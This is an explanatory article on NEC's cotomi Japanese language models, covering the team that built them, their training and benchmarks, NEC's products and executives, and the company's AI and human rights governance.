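# NEC's cotomi language model: its executives, its researchers and NEC's AI governance

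## The first model of 2023 and the researchers who built it

cotomi is a family of Japanese-language AI models that NEC Corporation has developed in its own laboratories since 2023 and sells mainly to companies and public bodies. NEC is a Japanese technology company whose main businesses are IT services and social infrastructure. According to NEC's *Takayuki Morita*, a profile of its president, the plan that the company began in 2026 has AI and cybersecurity at its core. NEC announced the first model on 6 July 2023, and NEC presented it under the name cotomi that December, together with a new Generative AI Center to sell it.

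A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. In training, software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the correct continuation becomes more likely. In *生成AIの研究開発と今後の方向性*, NEC's Ken Hanazawa (2024) illustrated the result with the opening of Natsume Sōseki's novel *I Am a Cat*, which an untrained model continued with random characters and a trained model continued with the words Sōseki wrote. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), in a note to *130 億パラメータの大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-13B」を構築* (2023), called the number of parameters one measure of a model's size and added that people generally associate a higher number with better performance.

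Training and using a language model both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that specialises in this arithmetic. The Osaka University D3 Center (2026), which runs the university's supercomputer, describes GPUs as practically indispensable for modern AI. A company can use a model over the internet on someone else's GPUs, or run it on-premises, meaning on its own machines, so that its data does not leave the building.

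In early 2023, most LLMs had been trained mainly on English text. Among openly released models, the largest Japanese one had 2.7 billion parameters, while Meta's OPT had 175 billion. In its July press release, NEC (2023) said that almost no model was both strong in Japanese and adaptable to a particular industry. In a team interview that NEC (2023) published in September, the researcher Junta Makio said that an English-based model may include celery in a traditional Japanese recipe.

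The leading general models have since closed this gap. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (2026) measured how accurately models turn written Japanese into its pronunciation, which is difficult because many characters have several readings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had error rates of 0.62 and 0.53 in two set-ups, while CALM3-22B, an open Japanese model with 22 billion parameters, had 14.30 and 22.81. The test compares very large models with a small one, so it cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of Japanese training text, but a customer choosing a model in 2026 faces the same comparison.

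### The supercomputer

NEC could attempt its own model because it had already decided to build a supercomputer for AI research. Takatoshi Kitano led the supercomputer's development. He joined NEC in 2003, and NEC's *Takatoshi Kitano* (2024) credits him with leading the development of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system for 1.3 billion people. He was Senior AI Platform Architect while NEC was building the machine, and was Director in the Global Innovation Strategy Division by July 2023.

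Akio Yamada, then the senior vice president responsible for research and development, defended spending billions of yen on the machine in *Accomplishing what once took several months in just a single day*, an NEC interview from before it opened. He said that most of the data for AI training is confidential, and that NEC wanted to keep customers' data in its own facilities and take full responsibility for it.

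The machine began full operation in March 2023. It has 116 servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, 928 in all. NEC (2023) puts its speed at more than 580 petaflops (580 quadrillion calculations a second) and its storage at 16 petabytes. GPUs that train one model together must exchange huge numbers of parameters at every step, so the connections between them can slow training. Kitano (2024) explains in *NEC's AI Supercomputer* that NEC addressed this by grouping servers in blocks of 16 on a 200-gigabit network and passing data between GPUs without going through the servers' ordinary processors. GPUs under such heavy use also fail more often than typical hardware, so monitoring software immediately removes any faulty server from the pool. NEC called the machine the largest of its kind at any Japanese company, based on its own research as of June 2023.

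### From LLaMA to the announcement

Masafumi Oyamada, who led the language model project, had previously worked in database research. He joined NEC in April 2013 and received his doctorate from the University of Tsukuba in 2018, according to NEC's *Masafumi Oyamada* (2024). In 2023 he was a director at NEC's Data Science Research Laboratories.

Meta released LLaMA, a language model free for academic use, in February 2023, and Oyamada began trying it "semi-privately" around March. Its Japanese disappointed him because the accuracy was low and, even when the sentences were Japanese, the thinking behind them did not seem to be. Reading the LLaMA paper, he began to think his own group could do something similar. He and his colleague Taro Yano had already spent three years on NEC Data Enrichment, a technology he described as a cluster of language models. He proposed the idea to the team, top management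 approved the use of the supercomputer, and full-scale work began in April.

Hundreds of NEC researchers shared the supercomputer, and Oyamada's team had it to themselves for only one month. Because of the Golden Week holidays, they had two weeks to prepare. Kosuke Akimoto, who designed and trained the model, recalled being anxious to start while Oyamada kept asking for one more comparative experiment. The team had already used the supercomputer, when only part of it was running, for a Japanese quiz competition between AI systems. Kunihiro Takeoka credited the data and know-how from that work for the smooth progress.

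All six members belonged to the Data Science Research Laboratories. NEC listed their posts and tasks as follows in September 2023.

| Researcher | Post | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Masafumi Oyamada | Director and Senior Principal Researcher | Project leader; overall design, programming interface and user interface |
| Kunihiro Takeoka | Special Researcher | Support throughout, from training text to evaluation |
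| Kosuke Akimoto | Senior Researcher | Model design and training on the supercomputer |
| Yuyang Dong | Special Researcher | Collecting and preparing the training text |
| Taro Yano | Researcher | Evaluation, and collecting data to improve performance |
| Junta Makio | Researcher | Evaluation and training |

NEC said in its press release that construction took approximately one month, which matches the month spent on the supercomputer. About three months passed between the start of the project and the announcement.

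### More data instead of more parameters

The model has 13 billion parameters, and NEC presented this modest size as a benefit to customers. In interviews that NEC (2023) published on the day of the announcement, Oyamada said that a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the GPUs, which multiplies the cost by ten and adds a large electricity bill. Larger models also take longer to answer.

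Kitano also mentioned in the same interviews that some language models would take 355 years to train on a single GPU, and that NEC had used 512 GPUs for its own. A month on 512 GPUs comes to about 43 GPU-years. Even allowing for differences between chips, the team did not have enough time to train one of the largest models.

Oyamada's answer was to keep the model small and increase the training data. Hanazawa later set out the research behind this choice. The work of training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore trade one for the other:

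- 140 billion parameters trained on 0.7 trillion tokens
- 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens

The two products are equal, so both training runs take about the same time, but in experiments the smaller model with more data performs better. The 2022 Chinchilla study put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. Meta then showed with LLaMA that a model keeps improving well beyond this ratio. Training on the extra data costs more, but the developer pays for it once, while the owner saves on every answer afterwards.

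Hanazawa acknowledged that developers can usefully repeat the same text only up to about four times, after which they do better to enlarge the model. Small models also store fewer facts and handle fewer languages. Neither NEC's press release nor the team's later technical article gives the number of training tokens for NEC's own model, so an outsider cannot tell whether NEC went past 260 billion, or by how much.

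### Architecture and training text

The technical article, *NEC's LLM with Superior Japanese Language Proficiency* (Oyamada, Akimoto, Dong and colleagues, 2024), appeared in June 2024 and covers the first model and improvements from the following months. It describes the model as a Transformer, the design behind most current LLMs. A Transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer several "attention heads" calculate how relevant earlier tokens are to the current one. NEC's model has 40 layers and 40 heads and represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, the same dimensions as the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

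The model's size follows from its dimensions. The number of parameters in each layer of a standard Transformer is about 12 times the square of the list length, which here is 12 × 5,120², or 315 million. The 40 layers have 12.6 billion parameters in total, and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers contain most of the rest.

Akimoto gave a more dramatic account in the team interview. He said that academic papers had rated the chosen architecture as a poor performer, but the team adopted it anyway after reading everything it could find. He did not name the architecture. The published dimensions are the same as LLaMA's, so the unusual part is presumably in details the article leaves out.

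The team split text into tokens with byte pair encoding, which starts from small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair, so that common words become single tokens. The merges came from 10 gigabytes of Japanese and English text. The main training ran on 64 servers with eight GPUs each. It adjusted the parameters after every batch of 4 million tokens, so 260 billion tokens would take 65,000 adjustments. The learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment, fell gradually from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵.

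At first the model handled passages of 2,048 tokens. When the team continued the training on longer documents, performance on short ones dropped. Positional Interpolation solved this by scaling down the position numbers of a long text to fit the range the model had been trained on.

The training text came mostly from the web and included Japanese, English and computer code, in proportions that NEC has not given. Oyamada also mentioned Aozora Bunko, a free online library of Japanese literature, and compared the search for the right mixture to blending whiskey. He said the big platform companies had no advantage in training data, since anyone can collect open web text.

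Cleaning that text proved harder than collecting it. Ordinary filters did not work well enough on advertising and adult pages, so Dong and his colleagues built classifiers that account for features of Japanese. Keeping only the clean text sometimes lowered the model's performance, but adding more text could also lower it if much of that text was noisy. Takeoka admitted that researchers everywhere still do not understand well what makes a text "good" for training, and the team decided by trying one version after another.

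### Instruction tuning

A model trained only this way can continue a text but cannot hold a conversation, so the team trained it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, with markers to show who is speaking. NEC employees and others wrote a large set of these dialogues, and the team used the model to generate more complex ones semi-automatically.

The team then aligned the model, which means training it to avoid harmful or unhelpful answers. They collected prompts from NEC staff and outside companies and had the tuned model write several answers to each. Each training example consisted of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. An algorithm called Direct Preference Optimization adjusted the model's parameters to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Oyamada and colleagues considered this more stable than the older method, which trains a separate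 model to score answers and then optimises against its scores.

According to Hanazawa, instruction tuning adds to what a model can do, while alignment trains it not to do some things it can do, such as producing unethical content or inventing answers. Oyamada and colleagues report that alignment improved human ratings and suppressed harmful output, but they give no figures for either, which makes this the least detailed part of the article even though NEC sells to public bodies.

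### The benchmarks

For the July press release, NEC tested the model on two parts of JGLUE, a standard set of Japanese comprehension tests. JCommonsenseQA asks general-knowledge questions with five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%. In JSQuAD, the model has to extract the answer to a question from a given document. In both tests, an answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly.

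| Test | Ability | Solved examples shown to the model first | NEC's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCommonsenseQA | Knowledge | 3 | 81.1% |
| JSQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2 | 84.3% |

The team did not fine-tune the model on the tests' own training questions, which makes the scores more meaningful. The comparison with competitors is weaker, because NEC did not name them and took the scores partly from its own experiments and partly from the original papers. It described the first result as "in the top class" and the second as above "the top vendor", and labeled the best Japanese competitor "LLM C (Japanese)".

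Oyamada and colleagues repeated the comparison with models available in October 2023, again identifying them by letter. NEC's model came first on JSQuAD, and on JCommonsenseQA it came first among Japanese models and second overall. The researchers also used Rakuda, a set of 40 open-ended questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4 compares two models' answers and picks the better one. NEC's model beat other Japanese-specialised models by a clear margin on Rakuda, but the researchers cautioned that so few questions, each with a single reply, measure only one aspect of dialogue.

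NEC did not name the models in its comparison, so nobody outside the company can repeat it. The Japan Times (2023) reported the model's "high Japanese-language proficiency" the next day, based on the announcement. That October, by contrast, NII released its own 13-billion-parameter model for universities and companies to use. Oyamada had said in July that NEC might offer part of its model as open source. The ranking did not last. NEC's *cotomi強化* (2024) charts a later test of Japanese conversation, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet above cotomi.

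### What the size means for a customer

The better-founded part of NEC's pitch concerns hardware, and simple arithmetic is enough to check it. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes. To answer anything, a GPU needs the parameters in its memory:

- 13 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 26 gigabytes
- 100 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes

One A100 GPU of the type in NEC's supercomputer has 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model leaves 54 gigabytes free, and the system needs some of that for working data, which grows when the model processes a long document or serves several people at once. The larger model's parameters alone would fill two and a half of these GPUs. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the memory needed for either model's parameters, usually with some loss of accuracy, but the larger model would still need 100 gigabytes, which is too much for one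 GPU.

A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its premises, for example, could run the 13-billion-parameter model on an ordinary server with one GPU. A 100-billion-parameter model needs at least three GPUs, which means a more expensive machine and a higher power bill. NEC needed the 512 GPUs only for training. The smaller model would give the hospital less breadth of knowledge, the weakness of small models that Hanazawa described. NEC planned to make up for this in part by tuning versions for individual companies on their own closed data.

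### The team since 2023

By June 2024, Oyamada had become a Research Fellow and group head. Akimoto was then a manager, Yano an assistant manager and Takeoka a special researcher with assistant manager rank, all in the same laboratory as Makio, who was listed without a title. Kitano was a Senior Research Fellow by December 2024. Yamada has risen furthest, and NEC's *Akio Yamada* lists him as Corporate Executive Vice President and Chief AI Officer from April 2026. Oyamada was still at NEC in June 2026, when the Okazaki Laboratory (2026) at the Institute of Science Tokyo announced that he had given a guest talk there.

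According to his personal page, Dong worked at NEC from 2019 to 2025 and has since worked at SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops its own Japanese language models. He has also been an invited associate professor at the University of Osaka since May 2026.

In spring 2026 NEC reorganised its research division, and the Data Science Research Laboratories became the Knowledge Science Research Laboratories. Nobuhiro Ueda, who joined NEC in 2024 after news of cotomi drew his attention to the company, said in NEC's *Shaping the Future* (2026) that foreign technology companies build universal models with resources NEC cannot match. He considers it more useful in the long term to work out how to apply such models than to keep racing to upgrade them.

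## The executives and the cotomi business from 2023 to 2026

NEC presented its plans for selling cotomi at NEC Innovation Day, an event for investors and journalists on 15 December 2023. The speakers were Motoo Nishihara, the Chief Technology Officer (CTO), and Toshifumi Yoshizaki, the Chief Digital Officer (CDO). According to NEC's account, Nishihara called foundation models, general-purpose AI models that include LLMs, the second biggest shock of his life, after the internet.

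Yoshizaki announced the name cotomi, which comes from *koto ga minoru*, Japanese for "things come to fruition". NEC uses the name for its language models and for the services that link them with other AI.

By then NEC had roughly doubled the model's high-quality training text, and the model could take in up to 300,000 Japanese characters at once. NEC (2023) said this was up to 150 times the capacity of other companies' models. A model with 1/150 of that capacity would be limited to 2,000 characters, but a month earlier OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo, which accepted 128,000 tokens.

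### Three phases of sales

Yoshizaki divided the sales plan into three phases:

1. NEC would build specialised models for individual customers. It was already working with 15 companies and universities, up from about ten in July, and had deliberately chosen different industries.
2. It would turn these models into packages for whole industries and sell them to dozens, hundreds or thousands of companies in each.
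3. Software companies and cloud providers would use cotomi in their own products through its API, the interface by which one program calls another.

NEC reached the second phase quickly in healthcare. At the event, it demonstrated a system that wrote a medical record from a recorded conversation between doctor and patient. By March 2024 it had begun selling MegaOak/iS, an electronic record system of this kind. NEC expected the technology to save each doctor 116 hours a year, which Hanazawa described as an estimate based on observing hospital work.

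When NEC announced the first model in July 2023, it set a target of about 50 billion yen in generative AI sales over three years (NEC, 2023). The target included model licences, dedicated hardware, software and consulting, so the total sales figure would not show how much cotomi itself had earned. In December NEC repeated the amount for "the next three years", which moved the end of the period from mid-2026 to the end of 2026. Its releases on the 2024 models contain no sales figures to compare with the target.

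### Who was in charge

Nishihara and Yoshizaki were executive officers under Takayuki Morita, NEC's president and chief executive. Morita joined the company in 1983. According to NEC, he headed its overseas operations for seven years from 2011, led the restructuring of its semiconductor business and became chief financial officer in 2018. NEC's *Toshifumi Yoshizaki* lists more than three decades at IBM Japan before his move to NEC in February 2019. He became CDO in April 2023, three months before NEC announced the first model.

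NEC set up its commercial organisation, the NEC Generative AI Hub, on 1 July 2023. The Hub sat directly under the CDO and included researchers, consultants, digital trust specialists and prompt engineers, who work out how to phrase instructions to a model. The Generative AI Center followed in December and brought together about 100 researchers from Japan, Germany and North America. NEC described the Center as a "virtual" integration, which suggests that the researchers stayed in their existing laboratories.

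Ken Hanazawa's affiliations fit that reading. At a September 2024 talk at Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, he listed both the Data Science Laboratories and the Center, but no job title. He had previously worked on speech recognition, translation and biometric authentication, and at NEC's North American laboratory. His slides place the laboratories in the Global Innovation Business Unit, which Nishihara headed until March 2026. cotomi's researchers were therefore on the CTO's side of the company, while the Hub was on the CDO's.

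NEC abolished its business units on 1 April 2026 and grouped the company into four domains, one of them Technology & Innovation. NEC's *Notice of changes in Members of the Board* (2026) lists the new posts.

| Executive | Post in December 2023 | Post from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takayuki Morita | President and chief executive | President and chief executive |
| Motoo Nishihara | CTO | Chief Technology Fellow, no longer an executive officer |
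| Toshifumi Yoshizaki | CDO | Chief Operating Officer for Technology & Innovation |
| Akio Yamada | Corporate Senior Vice President | Chief AI Officer |

Nobody in the April 2026 line-up has the title of CTO or Chief Digital Officer (CDO). The CDO had also been NEC's AI governance officer. Yamada comes closest to replacing both, since he is responsible for research and business development and also runs the AI Technology Services Division. Christopher White heads the Research & Development Division and was still president of NEC Laboratories America in December 2026.

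### The plan for 100 billion parameters

Nishihara also said in December 2023 that NEC was developing a model with 100 billion parameters and a new architecture for combining models of different sizes, including other companies' models.

Training the larger model would have been a much bigger undertaking than training the first. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 2 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ in total. If NEC's supercomputer averaged a fifth of its stated 580 petaflops, a realistic rate for a long training run, training would take the entire shared machine about four months.

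The next model, cotomi Pro, which NEC announced in April 2024, was almost certainly much smaller. NEC tested it at 16-bit precision on two L40S GPUs, each with 48 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the pair can hold at most 48 billion parameters. NEC gave no parameter count for cotomi Pro or its successors. It may have trained the 100-billion-parameter model for another purpose, but it did not present any of the later versions as that model.

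### How fast was cotomi Pro?

NEC (2024) announced cotomi Pro and a faster model, cotomi Light, on 24 April 2024. It compared Pro's quality with that of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and Light's with that of GPT-3.5-Turbo. All of these models are now old, but the speed claims show how much a headline can depend on which figure is chosen.

NEC's headline promised the quality of global models at more than ten times the speed. Further down, the release gives Pro's response time as about 87% faster than GPT-4's. If GPT-4 takes 100 seconds and Pro takes 87% less, Pro needs 13 seconds, and 100 ÷ 13 is about 7.7. The release contains five figures in all:

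| NEC's claim | What it refers to | Multiple of the other model's speed |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten times the speed | Both models, against "global LLMs" | Over 10 |
| About 87% faster | Pro's response time, against GPT-4 | 7.7 |
| More than five times faster | Pro on standard tests, against GPT-4 | Over 5 |
| About 93% faster | A document search system, against GPT-4 | 14.3 |
| More than 15 times faster | Light on standard tests, against GPT-4 | Over 15 |

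The two figures for Pro are compatible, but neither supports the headline. Only Light and the document search system are more than ten times as fast. NEC compared Light's speed with GPT-4 but its quality with GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the announcement's claims of GPT-4-level quality and tenfold speed apply to two different models.

The release's only footnote is on the "five times" claim and lists NEC's own hardware, the two L40S GPUs. In his version of the comparison, Hanazawa named two A100 GPUs instead and added that NEC had used OpenAI's models through OpenAI's cloud service. Response times from a cloud service include network delays and any wait caused by other customers. The test is therefore a fair guide to what an office worker would have experienced in 2024, but it does not show that cotomi was the more efficient model.

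NEC attributed part of the speed to a large Japanese vocabulary. A model with single tokens for more Japanese words takes fewer steps to write the same sentence.

### The second and third versions

| Version | Date | Main changes, according to NEC |
|---|---|---|
| cotomi Pro and Light | Announced April 2024 | New training method and architecture |
| cotomi Pro v2 and Fast v2 | On sale from December 2024 | Higher accuracy, at about twice the speed of a typical commercial model |
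| cotomi v3 | July 2025 | Splits tasks into steps and selects tools; accepts 128,000 tokens |

NEC (2024) claimed that the second version of cotomi had accuracy comparable to the world's leading models on Japanese MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning in which another AI model scores the answers out of ten. In NEC's accompanying chart of 23 models, Pro v2 came ninth and Fast v2 fourteenth, both above the original GPT-4. NEC tested its own models and took the other scores from a public ranking, so small differences in score mean little. NEC did not name the commercial model in its speed comparison, and the speeds are its own estimates.

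With cotomi v3, NEC moved into AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps instead of answering one question. In 2023 Nishihara had described a future function that would break a business process into tasks and assign AI models to them. According to *Advancement of Specialized Business Operations and Safe, Secure AI Utilization*, a paper in NEC's technical journal, v3 splits up work in this way and supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to other software. It can process up to 128,000 tokens at a time, or about 200,000 Japanese characters, fewer than the 300,000 NEC had announced in 2023.

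In April 2026 NII released two free, open Japanese models and reported that they beat GPT-4o on Japanese MT-Bench. GPT-4o had topped NEC's 2024 chart, ahead of cotomi Pro v2. The smaller NII model has 8 billion parameters, fewer than NEC's first model.

### Measures against wrong and harmful output

At the December 2023 event, NEC promised to assess the risks of its models with Robust Intelligence, an AI risk management company, before supplying them to customers. NEC listed invented facts, unethical content, leaks of personal data and cyberattacks as concerns. It said the assessments would follow global standards, but in its announcement it did not name the standards or say what result would stop a model from going on sale.

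NEC's most specific measures dealt with invented facts. Hanazawa's 2024 slides list a fact-checking function as NEC's response to customers who do not get the results they want. NEC's later paper describes technology that checks an answer for false or misleading statements and proposes corrections, so that staff do not have to verify everything by hand. The paper gives no error rates. A customer needs to know what share of false statements the software misses and what share of true ones it wrongly "corrects" before deciding how much checking staff can safely give up.

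### cotomi Agent

NEC began selling cotomi Agent in Japan in August 2026. It is a browser extension that operates a company's web-based systems on an employee's instructions, for example by filling in forms. NEC's technical paper describes a related technology, cotomi Act, which learns from how experts use their browsers and shares their methods with colleagues.

Individuals cannot buy the service. NEC says in the extension's privacy policy that an employer must sign a contract and issue the accounts, and that the extension collects no data until the user signs in.

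According to Telecompaper's *NEC begins selling business automation AI agent through Microsoft Marketplace*, the agent costs 15,000 yen per user per month, plus tax and a separate fee for a dedicated tenant, the customer's own section of the service. Without those extras, a 50-person department would pay 9 million yen a year. To earn a third of the 50 billion yen target in one year from this product alone, NEC would need about 93,000 users. Selling through Microsoft's online store resembles Yoshizaki's third phase, in which other technology companies would help NEC reach customers.

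### cotomi Gateway and MixLLM

cotomi Gateway, which NEC launched in November 2026, sits between a company's staff and the various AI models they use. Cloud Watch's *NEC、AIモデルの自動選定によりトークンコストを最適化する「cotomi Gateway」* (2026) lists confidentiality, difficulty, answer quality and cost among the factors that determine which model receives a request.

The software masks confidential information before a request leaves the company. This works well for improving the wording of a letter, where the customer's name makes no difference. But a request to compare the prices in two secret contracts would fail if the software hid the prices. When masking would interfere with a request, the Gateway can send it to a model on the company's own premises, according to Telecompaper's *NEC launches AI gateway to protect sensitive data and reduce token costs*.

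MixLLM, the method used to choose between models, was developed by Xinyuan Wang, an intern at NEC Laboratories America, with colleagues there and at Arizona State University. They presented it at a computational linguistics conference in 2025. NEC Labs America's *Our MixLLM Technology Brings Smarter, Lower-Cost AI to NEC's cotomi Gateway* (2026) classes it as a contextual bandit, a type of algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options and learns their value only by trying them. MixLLM chooses between models, using the user's request as the context.

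In simplified form, such a router predicts the quality and cost of each model's answer, subtracts a penalty for cost from the quality, and picks the highest score. Suppose a large model costs 10 units per answer and a small one costs 1, with a penalty of 0.01 per unit:

- For a simple question, the router expects a quality of 0.95 from the large model and 0.93 from the small one. The scores are 0.85 and 0.92, so the small model gets the request.
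- For a difficult legal question, it expects 0.90 and 0.60. The scores are 0.80 and 0.59, so the large model gets it.

The router then learns from the quality of the answer. It gets only the chosen model's answer, so it must occasionally try another model to check whether its predictions are still right.

NEC Labs America says the Gateway cuts token costs by 60 to 70% without loss of quality. The baseline is a company that sends everything to an expensive model. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much, the router has to send it 67 to 78% of the work to save that amount. A company whose staff already use cheap models for easy tasks would save less. The Gateway also removes less important words from long conversations, which NEC Labs America says cuts the input by up to 40%.

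### cotomi among other companies' models

A product that chooses between many companies' models does not depend on NEC having the best one. NEC's in-house AI service already offers cotomi alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, according to NEC (2025). About 56,000 people had registered for the service by January 2025.

On 4 December 2026 NEC announced a service that uses Anthropic's technology to modernise customers' old software. According to Cloud Watch's *NEC、自社のSI知見とClaude Codeを組み合わせたモダナイゼーション支援を開始* (2026), the service combines NEC's experience in building IT systems with a code modernisation plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. NEC also has a stake in Noetra, a Japanese foundation-model company that began full-scale research in July 2026, so it no longer has to rely solely on its own laboratories for a Japanese model.

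In 2024, Hanazawa gave three reasons for continuing to build models. He said Japan needs models rooted in its own language and culture for its economic security, and that a company has to know how to build a tool from scratch to master it. He also argued that NEC needs a distinctive strength, such as speed, to survive among competitors that invest far more.

The second reason is the strongest, because the same knowledge helps NEC tune, test and combine other companies' models. The other two are now weaker arguments for cotomi in particular. Customers who must keep their data on-premises can use any model with downloadable weights, and one of these, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, was already above cotomi Pro v2 in NEC's own chart. Those who also want a Japanese model can choose NII's. NEC can still be their single supplier for installation, tuning and support, and it still uses cotomi in its own products,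 such as the security agents in NEC's *「.JP（日本のサイバー空間）を守る」*.

The Japanese government is testing demand for domestic models. In May 2026 the Digital Agency (2026) signed contracts with five companies to try their models on Gennai, the government's internal AI platform, which it was opening to about 180,000 officials. The five models are NEC's cotomi v3 and those from NTT Data, SoftBank, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) reported in August that the agency would compare three Japanese models with Claude and Nova, so cotomi may not be included.

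The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) schedules the trial from about August 2026 to March 2027, with a public summary of results in winter 2026. From fiscal 2027, the agency intends to buy the models that do well in the trial.

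## The AI and Human Rights Principles and how NEC applies them

NEC adopted the NEC Group AI and Human Rights Principles, which it applies to cotomi, in April 2019, four years before the model appeared. NEC was already a large seller of face recognition. Its NeoFace system was well established by then, and British police have used it since 2023 to identify people they stop, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's facial recognition app is new, but the NEC tech behind it*.

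Matsubara, Tokushima and Shimamura, in *NEC's Initiatives on AI Governance toward Respecting Human Rights* (2024), list the dangers NEC had in mind, including biased decisions on loans and jobs, tracking without consent, and misuse of surveillance by governments. They also give commercial reasons, arguing that a scandal can end a service and make the public suspicious of AI in general, while too much caution loses a company business.

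In October 2018 NEC set up a Digital Trust Business Strategy Division to deal with these risks. Its guiding idea was "Human Rights by Design", which Biometric Update's *NEC creates division to formulate and apply human rights strategy to AI* describes as extending privacy by design to all human rights. The division drafted the Principles after talking to NEC's researchers, marketing staff and business divisions, and to outside experts, non-profit organisations and consumers.

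### The seven Principles

NEC (2019) published the Principles as seven articles of one or two sentences each.

| Principle | What NEC commits itself to in the English text | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Ensuring that AI does not lead to unfair discrimination | Which differences in treatment are unfair |
| Privacy | Respecting and protecting individuals' privacy | Whether people must consent, and how long anyone may keep their data |
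| Transparency | Striving for a framework that makes AI decisions explainable | Who can demand an explanation |
| Responsibility to explain | Explaining the effects, value and impacts of AI to all stakeholders | How NEC would reach people whom a customer's system scans |
| Proper utilization | Respecting human rights in its own use of AI, and ensuring that customers and partners do the same | What NEC does if a customer does not |
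| AI and talent development | Developing advanced technology and skilled people | Any limit on what NEC develops |
| Dialogue with multiple stakeholders | Taking in outside views to prevent human rights violations | Whether NEC must follow or publish the advice |

The fairness article gives NEC's engineers no way to decide whether a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches one person in 10,000 from one group and five in 10,000 from another. If police scan 100,000 people from each group, the system will produce 10 false matches in the first and 50 in the second.

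The Japanese text, which NEC reproduced in slides for a government meeting in December 2022, is weaker than the English one. Five of the seven articles end with *tsutomemasu*, "will strive to". In the transparency article NEC "aims" to build a way to explain decisions, and in the article on dialogue it "promotes" cooperation. The Japanese text also uses "appropriate" where the English has "comprehensive explanation".

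A company that promises to ensure a result breaks its promise if the result does not follow, but one that promises to strive for it only has to show that it tried. NEC does not state in either version which one prevails. Neither version lists forbidden uses or includes a procedure for people who believe NEC has broken the Principles.

### Who is responsible

NEC's *AI and Human Rights* sets out the chain of responsibility as it stood in fiscal 2025, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025:

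1. The board of directors oversees the Risk Control and Compliance Committee, which the Chief Risk and Compliance Officer (CRCO) leads.
2. The committee gives instructions to the AI governance officer, who at that time was the CDO.
3. The Digital Trust Strategy Office, the successor to the 2018 division, runs the internal rules for the CDO and works with the business divisions on individual projects.

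The Office reports to the governance officer on how the rules are working and recommends changes. The officer takes important matters, such as revisions of the Principles, to the committee. NEC's internal auditors check the arrangement separately.

As CDO, Yoshizaki was the AI governance officer until March 2026. In June 2024, Toshiya Shimamura was general manager of the Digital Trust department, Daisuke Tokushima was a director and Akihiko Matsubara was an assistant manager. Miho Naganuma also helped run the work that year.

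It is harder to establish who runs it now. In its *ESG Databook 2026*, published in July, NEC (2026) keeps the same chain but refers only to a "governance officer for AI and human rights", without giving the officer's name or corporate title or naming the head of the Office. Three people on NEC's (2026) list of executives for April 2026 have titles that would fit. Akio Yamada is Chief AI Officer, and Hiroshi Kodama, previously Chief Information Officer, is Chief AI Transformation Officer. Koji Tamefusa, the CRCO, is less likely because he would be taking instructions from the committee he leads.

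### One project from planning to operation

NEC checks a project for risks during planning and proposal, design and development, and operation and maintenance. NEC has not published a worked example of these checks, so this one is invented. A property company asks NEC for gates that open when a camera recognises a tenant's face.

In the planning phase, before NEC makes its offer, the project team goes through a risk check sheet with the Digital Trust Strategy Office and other departments. They consider the law, what NEC calls grey zones, where no law exists yet, and whether the public would accept the system. A tenant who refuses face recognition at the gates would need another way into the building, so the team might propose an entry card.

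During design and development, the team builds in the measures required by the first check, such as the card reader and a date for deleting former tenants' photographs. NEC also gives customers sample notices, prepared for entry control in particular, that explain to the public what a camera is for.

The checks continue once a system is in operation because customers change how they want to use it. If the landlord later wanted the same cameras to measure how long each tenant's employees spent at lunch, the team would have to do another assessment for the new purpose.

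NEC has added to this procedure over time. In 2023 it adopted a policy on generative AI, with guidelines, staff training and an internal help desk. *顔認証が利活用される社会を目指して* (Kato, 2024) presents ten "viewpoints" for the proper use of face recognition. In the year to March 2026 NEC revised the process so that the measures depend on each project's risk.

Neither Matsubara and colleagues nor the 2026 databook lists the questions on the check sheet, names the person who can stop a project, or gives the number of projects NEC has changed or refused. Without these details, people outside NEC cannot tell whether the checks have ever led it to lose a sale. NEC also rates itself on 21 goals from an earlier government guideline, using a five-level scale that runs from isolated efforts by individuals to continuous improvement. The 2022 slides explain the scale but contain no scores.

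### The Digital Trust Advisory Council

Since 2019 NEC has put questions about AI and human rights to a Digital Trust Advisory Council. The December 2022 slides list five members:

- Yoichiro Itakura, a lawyer at Hikari Sogoh Law Offices, who chaired it
- Asako Nagai, managing director of the Tokyo office of BSR, which advises companies on sustainability
- Yukiko Furuya, head of a consumer group concerned with sustainability
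- Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor at Keio University Law School
- Makoto Noguchi, a senior director in NEC's own Digital Trust department

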